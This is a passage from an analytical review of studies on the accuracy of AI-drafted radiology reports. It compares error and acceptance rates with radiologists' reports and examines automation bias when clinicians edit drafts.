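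The shoulder examples from Lee and colleagues show how a real finding can lead to a false one. The man with the dislocated left shoulder had surgical anchors in his upper arm bone, but Lingshu's draft described an old, unhealed fracture held together with hardware and did not mention the dislocation. For the woman with a calcium deposit in her shoulder, MSK-LLaVA correctly reported the calcification but not its exact location.

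### How much evidence there is

The table compares what each study tested and how.

| Study | Source of the drafts or answers | How they were judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, ratings | MSK-LLaVA, from radiographs of 100 patients | Two musculoskeletal radiologists, by consensus | 57% acceptable as written, 11% unacceptable |
| Lee and colleagues, reader study | Three physicians, with and without AI, on 116 examinations | Reference set by two radiologists | Fracture accuracy rose from 88.2% to 94.3% |
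| Palau and colleagues | Five model families, by default from one MRI slice | Automatic scores and disc grades | Balanced accuracy of 50% to 57% for each disc |
| Zanardo and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, from written findings | Five blinded raters, without images | Lower quality than human reports, no false statements in 21 reports |
| Mall and colleagues | Harrison.Rad 1.5, from X-rays | Mostly software and language models | 88.8% on multiple-choice questions, 64.8% on open questions |
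| *MeniOmni* | General-purpose models, for meniscus injuries | Automatic scores | Best clinical score of 52.4 |

Only the first row comes from an audit in which radiologists checked complete drafts written from images, and it covers one model at one hospital. Lee and colleagues trained MSK-LLaVA on examinations from the same hospital, and about 97% of the radiographs came from one manufacturer's equipment. Drafts could be worse at a hospital with different machines or reporting habits. The good fracture results at the second hospital are reassuring, but they come from only one more site.

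The evidence is weakest for rare findings. The two MSK-LLaVA test sets together contain seven dislocations, and the model found three, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 82%. Measuring it to within 10 percentage points would take nearly 100 dislocations. That would mean auditing about 2,400 examinations if 4 in 100 patients had a dislocation, as in the first test set.

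Adding dislocations on purpose, as Sharma and colleagues did with catheters and tubes, would need far fewer examinations.

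## Error rates in chest, CT and other drafts

There is much more evidence on chest X-ray drafts than on musculoskeletal ones. Of the 101 studies Huang and colleagues reviewed, 36 were about chest X-rays, and in some of these the reviewers also checked the radiologists' own reports on the same images. An AI error rate is hard to interpret without the radiologists' error rate for comparison. Serious errors in 5% of a system's drafts would be alarming if the hospital's radiologists made them in 1% of their reports, but encouraging if they made them in 10%.

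### Early results

In most of the first evaluations, raters chose which of two reports they preferred. Med-PaLM M, a general medical model that Google presented in 2023, wrote chest X-ray reports that raters preferred to the originals in 40.5% of cases, according to Tran and colleagues. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023), emergency physicians rated reports on 500 chest X-rays. They judged the AI reports about as accurate as those of the hospital's own radiologists, and better written than those of radiologists working remotely.

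Flamingo-CXR, a later Google model, came closer to matching the radiologists. Huang and colleagues report that at least half of the raters judged its reports equivalent or preferable to the clinicians' reports in 77.7% of 300 cases from one dataset and 56.1% of 303 from another. Both the model's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors.

*Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), which presents the model Med-Gemini, gives lower figures for Flamingo-CXR than the 56.1% and 77.7%. On MIMIC-CXR, Flamingo-CXR's reports were as good as or better than the originals for 45% of normal examinations and 42% of abnormal ones. Given this discrepancy, the two accounts must differ in how they combined the raters' judgments or which cases they used.

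Med-Gemini itself reached 57% on normal examinations and 43% on abnormal ones. MedGemma, a smaller open model, reached 68% and 49% (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*). Google developed all three models, and the raters and cases may have differed, so the trend is approximate. Most of the improvement was on normal X-rays, where a draft can match the radiologist's report by reporting nothing wrong. On abnormal X-rays, raters still judged about half of MedGemma's drafts worse than the radiologist's report.

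Sellergren and colleagues also report that 81% of MedGemma's drafts would probably lead to the same clinical decisions as the original report, or better ones. About one draft in five could therefore lead to a worse decision.

### Five models and radiologists on the same emergency patients

The Seoul study by Lim and colleagues, published in June 2026, compared drafts from five models with radiologists' reports on the same 478 emergency patients. The three blinded reviewers gave 3b, the worst RADPEER score, in 13.9% of their ratings of the radiologists' reports. The rate was 5.3% for AIRead, 16.8% for MedGemma, 24.5% for MAIRA-2, 25.9% for MedVersa and 43.0% for Lingshu.

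If scores of 2b (understandable but clinically significant misses) are included, the rate is 30.3% for the radiologists, 20.3% for AIRead and 27.9% for MedGemma. MedGemma did worse than the radiologists on the narrower measure and about the same on this wider one.

The radiologists received a 2b in 16.4% of ratings and AIRead in 15.0%, so nearly all of AIRead's advantage was in the errors that reviewers considered inexcusable. Reviewers judged 60% of MedGemma's significant errors inexcusable, compared with 46% of the radiologists' and 75% of Lingshu's. This fits the earlier point that different things are hard for models than for people, so a radiologist who checks a draft only for subtle findings could overlook an obvious error.

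Reviewers also found AIRead's drafts the most acceptable. They rated them usable with at most minor revision 84.5% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the radiologists' reports, and usable without changes 58.2% of the time, compared with 43.5%.

Some features of the study may have helped AIRead. It is a commercial product, and the paper lists its developer, Soombit.ai, among its affiliations. The human baseline may also be weak, because radiology residents wrote most of the reports until February 2024, and board-certified radiologists wrote the rest while covering the whole emergency workload during the doctors' strike. The reviewers could also compare all six reports on an X-ray, which a radiologist on an emergency shift cannot do.

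This study counted text as a hallucination only if no single frontal X-ray could support it. By that narrow definition, the hallucination rates were 0.3% for AIRead, 5.4% for MedGemma, 11.0% for Lingshu, 12.3% for MedVersa and 17.4% for MAIRA-2. MedGemma's median draft had 275 words and MAIRA-2's had 19, so long drafts were not the cause. A better explanation for MAIRA-2's rate is that its developers built it to use earlier images and reports, and Lim and colleagues gave it neither. It may do better in a hospital that supplies them.

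In AIRead, by contrast, an image encoder first locates regions that may be abnormal and sorts them into 61 categories of finding, and a language model then writes the report from the result, according to the supplement to Lim and colleagues' paper. This may be why the drafts so rarely included comparisons or patient histories, though the study did not test that explanation.

### A model that sees earlier examinations

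Sharma and colleagues trained MAIRA-X on about 2.4 million Mayo Clinic examinations. The model can use a patient's earlier examinations. Nine radiologists took part in the blinded comparison, with three rating each examination. The researchers left out 39 of the 600 examinations because a rating was missing or invalid.

For the 561 that remained, MAIRA-X's drafts had at least one clinically significant error in 4.6% of ratings, compared with 3.0% for the original reports. That is about 16 more per 1,000 ratings, and the data are compatible with anything from about 4 to 29 more.

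Most of the difference in quality between the drafts and the original reports came from omissions. The reviewers found at least one missing sentence in 12.7% of drafts and 8.0% of original reports, and a sentence that needed changing in 12.3% of drafts and 11.0% of original reports. A hospital using MAIRA-X would therefore do well to focus on what the drafts leave out.

The study's abstract emphasises that 97.4% of the AI sentences were acceptable, almost the same as the 97.7% for the radiologists' sentences. The gap was wider for whole reports, where 79.3% of the AI drafts needed no changes, compared with 84.6% of the originals. These results are consistent, because if 2.6% of sentences contain an error and the errors fall independently, a nine-sentence report has about a 21% chance of containing at least one. Radiologists sign whole reports, so the report-level figure is more useful.

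The reviewers found an average of 0.29 errors per draft and 0.22 per original report. Clinically significant errors averaged 0.06 per draft and 0.03 per original report. These rates are low for a study of this kind, even though about 60% of the 600 examinations were of patients with catheters or tubes, which are hard to report correctly.

### Catching more, with more false alarms

Hwang and colleagues' 2025 study, in which seven thoracic radiologists judged drafts without reference reports, tested KARA-CXR, another model from Soombit.ai. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) reports that the X-rays came from 1,539 people in an intensive care unit, an emergency department, a health check-up programme and a public outpatient collection. It adds that the researchers compared drafts with radiologists' reports in every setting except intensive care.

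Under the standard criterion, which allows minor revision, reviewers accepted 88.4% of the AI drafts and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They accepted 66.8% of the drafts and 75.7% of the radiologists' reports without any revision. Most of the radiologists surveyed said the drafts were not yet reliable enough to replace human reports.

The drafts and the radiologists' reports were rated almost equally acceptable, but they contained different mistakes. According to AuntMinnie, the drafts caught 81.2% of X-rays with an abnormality that needed referral, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. But the drafts correctly cleared 81.0% of X-rays without such an abnormality, compared with 93.6% for the radiologists' reports.

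Whether the drafts or the radiologists' reports contain fewer errors therefore depends on how many patients have an abnormality. If these rates applied at a check-up clinic where 50 of 1,000 people have such an abnormality, the drafts would catch about 11 more of them than the radiologists' reports but wrongly flag about 120 more healthy people. In an emergency department where 500 of 1,000 have one, the drafts would catch 109 more and wrongly flag about 63 more. The two would make the same number of errors when about 37% of patients have an abnormality. This comparison assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is rarely true. For example, missing a lung cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

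### The largest reader study

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025) has the most ratings. All four radiologists rated three reports for each of 2,145 chest X-rays, one by the researchers' own specialised model, one by a radiologist and one by GPT-4Vision, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They would have signed 70.5% of the specialised model's drafts without changes, 73.3% of the radiologists' reports and 29.6% of GPT-4Vision's drafts.

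The raters also ranked the three reports on each X-ray, and the specialised model's came first in 60.0% of rankings. EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs* adds that the radiologists' reports most often came second. But the model's drafts were accepted slightly less often than the radiologists' reports. Raters may have preferred the drafts because they included more findings, while still wanting to correct something in them, but the published results don't show why.

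The model Hong and colleagues tested found 181 of 190 cases of pneumothorax (95.3%). In Lim and colleagues' study, MedGemma found only 2 of 9 and Lingshu found none. The two studies used different reference standards as well as different models. Hong and colleagues checked the drafts against radiologists' readings of the X-rays, so a pneumothorax counted only if a radiologist could see it on the X-ray. Lim and colleagues used CT, which shows small pneumothoraces that may not be visible on an X-ray.

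In one of the study's examples, the draft was both better and worse than the radiologist's report. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*, the draft correctly reported a broken left collarbone that the radiologist's report left out. Two of the three radiologists who set the reference confirmed the fracture. But the draft also reported a pneumothorax on the same side, which none of the three saw, and mentioned a CT scan that the model never received. An audit would count two errors in the draft and one in the radiologist's report. If the false pneumothorax finding led to a chest tube, it would be more harmful than the missed fracture.

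### CT drafts compared with a fixed normal report

CT drafts do much worse than chest X-ray drafts. The broadest test of CT drafts has no human baseline, because Corbière and colleagues used the radiologist's report as the reference and so counted it as error-free. They instead compared the models with a template report for a normal scan. This is a sensible minimum standard, since a radiologist without an AI draft might well start from such a template and edit it.

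One study ran 13 models on four public CT collections, for 41 runs in all, and counted clinically significant errors with RadMatch. In 38 runs, the models' drafts had significantly more of these errors than the template, by up to 3.2 per report. Two runs had fewer, both on the chest CT collection CT-RATE, where NV-Reason-CT made 1.67 per report and nnFoundationViT made 1.91, compared with 2.11 for the template. In the remaining run, on the abdominal collection Merlin-CT, nnFoundationViT was level with the template.

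A model can lose to a report written without looking at the scan because of how errors add up. The template misses nearly every significant finding but invents none. A model improves on it with each finding it gets right and falls behind with each one it invents, so approximately

model's errors − template's errors = significant findings invented − significant findings correctly reported

On Merlin-CT, the template made 5.34 significant errors per report, nearly all of them missed findings. Outside CT-RATE, no model correctly reported more than 25% of the significant findings, which would be about 1.3 per report on Merlin-CT. A model that reached 25% would therefore beat the template only if it added fewer than 1.3 unsupported significant findings per report. Across the CT collections, models added between 0.4 and 3.2. Some of these were findings that a model tended to report regardless of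 the scan, such as atelectasis in CT-CHAT's reports.

The template is unsuitable as a final report because it describes every scan as normal. The comparison shows only that most of these models' drafts would give a radiologist more significant errors to correct than the template would. The best result was 1.67 errors per report compared with 2.11 for the template, which is less than half a correction fewer.

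RadMatch's counts probably exaggerate the gap, because it tends to rate too many errors as significant. This would penalize models that invent findings more than a template that invents none. But on most of the collections, the gap is wide enough that correcting for this would probably not reverse the result.

The template did worse against chest X-ray models. Corbière and colleagues tested 10 models on three collections, and 6 of the 30 runs beat the template. On MIMIC-CXR, which has many seriously ill patients, the best model, CheXagent-2, had 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the template. The best models on MIMIC-CXR reported about half of the significant findings correctly.

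On IU X-ray, the best model made 0.37 significant errors per report, almost the same as the template's 0.38. Both rates are low because most of those X-rays are normal.

### Impressions and restructured text

Drafts written from existing text have lower error rates, but reviewers check them against that text, not the images. *Comparison of AI-Generated Radiology Impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested impressions for 200 CT reports at a cancer centre in Florida. Each report had the original radiologist's impression, one by a commercial system trained on the centre's past reports, and one by a general-purpose language model. The ten raters were the four radiologists who had written the reports, three other radiologists and three oncologists, and they did not know where each impression came from.

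The original radiologists slightly preferred their own impressions to the commercial system's, though the difference could be due to chance, and the other radiologists had no preference. Both groups strongly preferred the originals and the commercial system's impressions to the general-purpose model's, which averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the originals and 34 for the commercial system's. The oncologists, who are the intended readers of these impressions, had no clear preference. Half of the fourteen authors work for Rad AI, the company that makes the commercial system.

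All three sources had average harm ratings between 1.01 and 1.21, close to the bottom of the scale. These low ratings are reassuring, but they don't establish that few impressions were wrong, because the raters barely agreed on which ones were correct. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.09 to 0.03 for correctness and clinical usefulness. The study also reports ratings rather than a count of errors, so it has no error rate to compare with the others.

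Restructuring has the clearest error rate of the text-only tasks. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort German free-text reports into 150 templates, with no human checking the output. Five radiology residents then compared 920 of the structured reports with the original text, field by field. They found content unsupported by the original in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). At a 1% error rate, an archive of 2 million reports would contain about 20,000 with unsupported content.

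Choosing the right template was a bigger problem. In a random sample of 914 reports, the model chose a suitable template for 82.3%, but for only 54.1% of the reports that covered more than one body region. The residents corrected only reports whose template they considered suitable, so the 1.0% and 1.5% figures exclude any errors caused by an unsuitable template.

The error rate again depends on whether fields or whole reports are counted. The residents left 88.7% of the fields unchanged, but only 7.6% of the X-ray reports and 25.6% of the CT reports were right in every field. Many of the corrections may have been small, because the rating counted a missing word the same as a missing diagnosis.

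### Why the rates can't be ranked

The table converts the results into rates of failure where possible, so that a lower figure is better in every row.

| Study | Drafts | What counts as a failure | AI | Radiologists' reports or other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | AIRead, 478 emergency chest X-rays | Reviewer's rating of 3b | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Lim and colleagues | Four other models, same X-rays | Reviewer's rating of 3b | 16.8% to 43.0% | 13.9% |
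| Sharma and colleagues | MAIRA-X, 561 chest X-ray examinations | At least one clinically significant error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Hwang and colleagues | KARA-CXR, chest X-rays outside intensive care | Needs more than minor revision | 11.6% | 10.8% |
| Hong and colleagues | Specialised model, 2,145 chest X-rays | Reviewer would not sign it unchanged | 29.5% | 26.7% |
| Sellergren and colleagues | MedGemma, chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR | Likely to lead to a worse decision than the original report | 19% | None, as the original is the standard |
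| Corbière and colleagues | NV-Reason-CT, the best of 13 models on CT-RATE | Significant errors per report | 1.67 | 2.11 for the normal template |
| Puttkammer and colleagues | Restructured X-ray and CT reports | Any unsupported content | 1.0% to 1.5% | None |

The AI error rates for MAIRA-X and AIRead are not directly comparable, although MAIRA-X's is slightly lower. The radiologists' own error rates were 3.0% in the MAIRA-X study and 13.9% in the AIRead study, and the gap is larger under similar definitions. Sharma and colleagues, at the Mayo Clinic, counted any clinically significant error, understandable or not. The nearest equivalent in the Seoul study of AIRead is a rating of 2b or 3b, which 30.3% of the radiologists' reports received, ten times the Mayo Clinic rate. One group of radiologists is unlikely to be ten times worse than the other. The patients, the working conditions and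 the strictness of the reviewers differed, and these differences affect the AI rates as much as the radiologists' rates.

Reviewers would use 43.5% of radiologists' reports unchanged in the study by Lim and colleagues, 54% in the *CXR-LLaVA* study, 73.3% for Hong and colleagues, 75.7% for Hwang and colleagues and 84.6% for Sharma and colleagues. This range of 41 percentage points is another sign of how much the results depend on the reviewers and cases. It is far wider than the gap between AIRead, MAIRA-X or KARA-CXR and the radiologists in the same study.

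Results also vary for what appears to be a single model, KARA-CXR. Hong and colleagues trained their model on 8.8 million X-rays and reports from 42 hospitals, which matches AuntMinnie's description of KARA-CXR's training data. Reviewers would have used 70.5% of the drafts unchanged in Hong and colleagues' study and 66.8% in Hwang and colleagues'. In a third study of KARA-CXR, which used 756 public X-rays, acceptability rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The model did not change during that study, so some of the rise probably came from the people using and judging it.

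Results also depend on which X-rays are used. Med-Gemini's drafts were clinically acceptable for 72% of examinations in MIMIC-CXR and 88% in a second collection.

The safest comparison is between the AI and human figures in the same row, since the same reviewers judged both on the same images. Gaps in different rows can't be ranked against each other because the human baselines differed. AIRead beat radiologists who were mostly residents or were covering for striking colleagues, while MAIRA-X fell slightly short of a much stronger baseline.

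### What the systematic review found

Huang and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to combine published results. They planned to pool any outcome that at least two studies had measured in a compatible way, but no outcome qualified. Only 36 of the 101 studies reported a clinically relevant human evaluation, safety or workflow result, and the rest relied on automatic scores or other technical measures. Their search ended in May 2026, so the review does not include the Seoul study or the MedGemma paper.

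The reviewers judged no study to be at low risk of bias. They rated the risk as moderate in 15 studies, high in 72 and serious in 14. They also rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for acceptance, preference, safety and workload, so better studies could easily change the results in either direction.

The review's main safety figures come from Hong and colleagues. Raters found a missed finding in 18.5% of ratings of the AI drafts and 17.8% of ratings of the radiologists' reports, and a false finding in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. The count behind the 11.3% is almost certainly 971 of 8,580, as in the review's summary table. The review's text gives 1,527, which would be 17.8%. That is the count of missed findings in the radiologists' reports, apparently copied into the wrong place. Hong and colleagues' abstract does not include the counts of false findings, so this correction rests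 on the arithmetic.

The review rated 66 of the 68 technical validation studies at high risk of bias and the other 2 at serious risk because of how they handled failed drafts, such as empty, cut-off or unusable ones. Suppose a system fails to produce a usable draft for 10 of 100 patients, and 9 of the other 90 drafts have a significant error. Researchers who leave out the failures can publish an error rate of 10%, even though 19 of the 100 patients did not get a draft free of significant errors. A radiologist would notice an empty draft at once, so it is less dangerous than a hidden error, but it still loses the time that the system was supposed to save. A draft that breaks off halfway is more worrying because it may look complete.

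## Whether errors are caught before the report is signed

Most of the error rates above are for unedited drafts. An invented fracture does no harm if the radiologist deletes it, so the rate that matters to patients is the one in signed reports.

An audit can't show how often radiologists catch errors before signing, because its reviewers work under different conditions. They have a reference and a list of error types, and their only task is to look for mistakes. A radiologist on a shift has to interpret the images, edit the text and sign it before moving on to the next patient, and leaving the draft unchanged is always the quickest option.

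The share of errors that the radiologist corrects links the two rates. MAIRA-X's drafts had an error rate of 4.6%, compared with 3.0% for the original reports, so radiologists who edited the drafts would have to correct just over a third of the errors to match the originals, assuming they added none. For Lingshu's drafts in the Seoul study, the share would be about two thirds.

### Automation bias

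Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when the available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for this bias. Each graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Every image came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed a new AI system had produced, but the researchers had chosen the grades themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026) gives the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

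| Readers | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes any help from the correct suggestions, so it probably overstates the harm from the wrong ones. The grades also had no consequences for patients. Sánchez adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than clinical mammography systems make. This objection is weaker for draft reports, because several of the models described earlier made serious errors about that often.

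Advice from people can cause the same problem. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. A radiologist who edits a trainee's draft therefore faces a similar risk, though a trainee's mistakes may be easier to predict.

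A draft can also mislead by omitting a finding. In a small study, researchers tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers as they interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when using the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, but the study is the closest parallel to an omission in a draft, and it suggests that an omission can draw the reader's attention away from the abnormality.

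In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists each read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries twice, at least four weeks apart. They read the scans once with a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) and once without it. The program had marked at least one normal vessel in 10 of the scans. The table shows how the readers judged these false marks. Each group of three readers gave 30 ratings per session.

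| Readers | "Certainly not present", without AI | "Certainly not present", with AI | Follow-up MRI advised, without AI | Follow-up MRI advised, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the inexperienced readers changed their ratings by more than chance could easily explain. They also gained the most from the program, finding 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

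The design of Kim and colleagues' study encouraged trust in the program, since readers saw five correct examples beforehand and were told to look at the program's marks before the original images. Even so, the very experienced readers did not follow the false marks.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. The same legal concern could make a radiologist reluctant to delete "possible fracture" from an AI draft.

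The proposed remedies have had little testing. An RSNA press release on the mammography experiment lists three of Dratsch's ideas: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Training alone may not be enough. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's advice contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course helped.

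### Editing drafts that contain planted errors

Unlike a suggested grade or a mark on a scan, a draft contains many statements, and the radiologist has to turn it into a finished report. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) studied this process in a small pilot, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. One board-certified radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a normal template for half the scans and from a simulated AI draft for the other half.

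GPT-4 wrote the drafts by inserting the findings of the original reports into a normal template. In half the cases, the researchers also had it add one to three errors, such as invented or missing findings. An experienced radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

The 30 reports that began as drafts contained 8 significant errors (0.27 per report), and the 29 that began as templates contained 11 (0.38 per report). This difference could easily be due to chance. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, although one of the three readers took longer on average with the drafts.

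The result is mildly reassuring about planted errors, because only 8 significant errors remained, planted or otherwise. But Acosta and colleagues do not report how many of the planted errors the readers caught. The reporting screen also highlighted every abnormal statement in the draft, true or false, which would help a reader notice an invented finding but not a missing one. Apart from the planted errors, the drafts came from radiologists' own reports, so they were much more accurate than the CT drafts described in the previous section. Four of the seven researchers work part-time for a company that develops AI for radiology.

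Studies with real drafts have mostly used chest X-rays. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a prospective study of the drafting model Janus-Pro-CXR, found that junior radiologists who edited its drafts wrote slightly better reports than colleagues who worked without them, with average quality scores of 4.36 and 4.12 respectively. A senior radiologist corrected both sets before the hospital issued a report, so the junior radiologists were not the last check. The gain is consistent with the MSK-LLaVA reader study, in which inexperienced physicians missed fewer fractures with drafts but seemed to copy some false findings.

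Drafts also influence what experienced readers write. Diagnostic Imaging's news article *Study* describes a 2025 experiment in which five radiologists edited chest X-ray drafts. In one case, the draft mentioned "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars. Four of the five included the calcifications in their reports, and only one kept a nodule finding. The draft may have been right, but if it was wrong, four reports would have replaced a finding that might need follow-up with one that doesn't. Across a subset of 258 X-rays, however, the drafts raised the radiologists' sensitivity for abnormalities of the lung lining from 77.7% to 87.4%.

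### Drafts in daily use at Northwestern

The best evidence from daily practice comes from Northwestern Medicine, the 12-hospital system in and around Chicago whose peer review of signed reports was described earlier. Its researchers built a model that drafts a report for every plain X-ray, whatever the body part, within seconds. The model receives the images, the reason for the examination and the latest earlier X-ray of the same area, so it can compare the new images with the old. Approved radiologists can load the draft as a template and edit it, but they must attest that they interpreted the images independently and amended the draft as needed.

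*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025) compares 11,980 readings that used a draft with 11,980 earlier readings by the same 22 radiologists. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts did not get faster over the same period.

Time savings varied widely among the 22 radiologists, and 7 took longer with the drafts, according to the paper's supplement. Multiplying each radiologist's average saving by their number of readings shows that one chest radiologist accounts for about four fifths of all the time saved. This radiologist's average time fell from 143.5 to 84.8 seconds over nearly 3,000 readings. The overall estimate still held when the researchers left out each radiologist in turn, but such uneven savings raise the question of whether the fastest editors check the drafts as carefully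 as the rest.

The peer review assessed the accuracy of 800 signed reports, split equally between chest and non-chest X-rays and between readings before and after the drafts were introduced. Four radiologists rated each group, with musculoskeletal specialists rating the non-chest reports. Each rater first interpreted the images, then scored the report from 1 to 4. A score of 4 meant the report handled every finding appropriately, and a 2 meant it got critical findings wrong.

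The raters scored reports that began as AI drafts about the same as reports written without them. Non-chest reports scored lower than chest reports, with no sign that the drafts had widened the gap. Rates of omissions, unnecessary content and errors of context were also similar with and without drafts.

The non-chest result is the only direct evidence on signed musculoskeletal reports, and its 400 reports came from only four radiologists. The median number of word changes was 63% of the draft's length for non-chest X-rays and 31% for chest X-rays. The heavier editing suggests that the radiologists read closely, but it may also mean that the drafts were poor or that each radiologist had a preferred style.

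A finding of no difference doesn't prove the reports were equally accurate. With 200 reports on each side, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of reports with a critical error. Using four raters helps somewhat, but they gave identical accuracy scores to only 58.2% of the non-chest reports.

The researchers also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists add after signing. There were 16 in 11,980 readings before the drafts were introduced and 17 in 11,980 readings with them. Radiologists add an addendum only if somebody notices the error, so the count would miss any mistake that the draft introduced and nobody questioned. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025), a preview of a conference talk, describes a larger Northwestern study that used the same measure. It covered 52,230 CT examinations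 and reported no difference in the addendum rate, with an estimated saving of 5.7 minutes per report.

A separate part of the X-ray study shows the kind of error that a radiologist editing a draft would need to catch. The researchers ran a program that searched the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraces needing urgent attention, without showing the alerts to anyone. Radiologists identified 33, and the program had flagged 24 of them. In 8 of the 9 it missed, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. When a draft wrongly rules out a faint finding, the error is hard to catch if the reader is already inclined to agree with the text.

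The drafts were sometimes more accurate than the doctors' readings. One emergency patient went home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax on an X-ray that the program had flagged. The hospital called the patient back six hours later.

### Prefilled knee MRI reports

Carey's *Good news, bad news about AI for knee MRI reports* describes a Swiss study of how AI affects knee MRI reporting. The study covered 1,285 consecutive examinations from ten private radiology centres between September 2023 and October 2024. Eight radiologists, four of them musculoskeletal specialists, first reported without AI, then with AI results available separately, and finally with a template that the AI had already filled in.

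The prefilled template cut reporting time by 13.4% overall and by 17.5% for the general radiologists. Showing the AI results separately saved no time. Because the radiologists used the three methods in sequence, some of the time saved may reflect growing familiarity with the templates. Dargan reports in the conference's *Daily Bulletin* that 75% of the radiologists felt the AI made their work easier.

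None of the published accounts includes an error count. Yee, in *AI-assisted reporting for knee MRI enhances workflow efficiency*, says that the researchers took reporting times from the centres' information systems, which do not record whether a meniscus was really torn. The study therefore shows that prefilling is faster but not whether it is safe. Measuring safety would require a second reading of the signed reports by specialists, or a comparison of the reports with surgical findings in patients who had surgery.

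The format also adds a risk. According to Dargan, the AI fills in both the description and the impression. If it wrongly reports a partial tear of the anterior cruciate ligament, the two sections agree on the error, and the radiologist has to delete it from both.

### Accepting more drafts without changes

Radiologists' behaviour may also change as they get used to drafts. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, discussed earlier, five radiologists read the 756 X-rays in seven successive batches. They approved 54.6% of KARA-CXR's drafts without revision at first and 60.2% later, and their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds.

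The rise could mean that the radiologists learned, correctly, that they could trust the drafts. Someone new to a system may reword accurate sentences at first and later stop. The rise could also mean that the radiologists checked less carefully. Both explanations predict more approvals and shorter times.

Suppose 35 of every 100 drafts contain an error that needs correcting, and a radiologist approves 55 drafts without edits at first and 60 later. If the five extra drafts all come from the 65 that need no correction, the radiologist has only stopped making needless edits. If they all come from the 35 with errors, five more reports are signed with errors. The approval rate is the same in both cases.

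Some evidence suggests that the radiologists' trust in the drafts was justified. Radiologists who judged drafts from what appears to be the same model, without having to edit them, would have used 66.8% to 70.5% unchanged. The 60.2% approval rate is still below that, although the X-rays were different. It was also higher for normal X-rays (68.9%) than for abnormal ones (52.6%), so the radiologists were still distinguishing between easy and hard cases.

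The results are less certain for abnormal X-rays. Two other radiologists assessed the results, and Radiology Business reports that their agreement and quality scores stayed stable for normal X-rays but varied significantly for abnormal ones. The researchers say that greater comfort with the drafts "did not necessarily impact the diagnostic accuracy of the final reports". They call for prospective studies of whether exposure changes the threshold for accepting a draft. A simpler test would plant the same number of known errors in every batch and check whether radiologists catch fewer over time.

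Long-term use of AI might also weaken the skill radiologists need to check its drafts. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy. After 19 experienced specialists in Poland began using AI that points out growths, their detection rate for precancerous growths in procedures done without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so something else may have caused the drop. Nobody has run a comparable study of radiologists who edit drafts.

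### What proofreading software can see

Software might catch errors that radiologists miss by checking the report before they sign it. The scoring methods described earlier won't work here because they need a reference report, which doesn't exist for a new patient. Language models can instead proofread the report for statements that contradict each other, using only its text and perhaps the reason for the examination.

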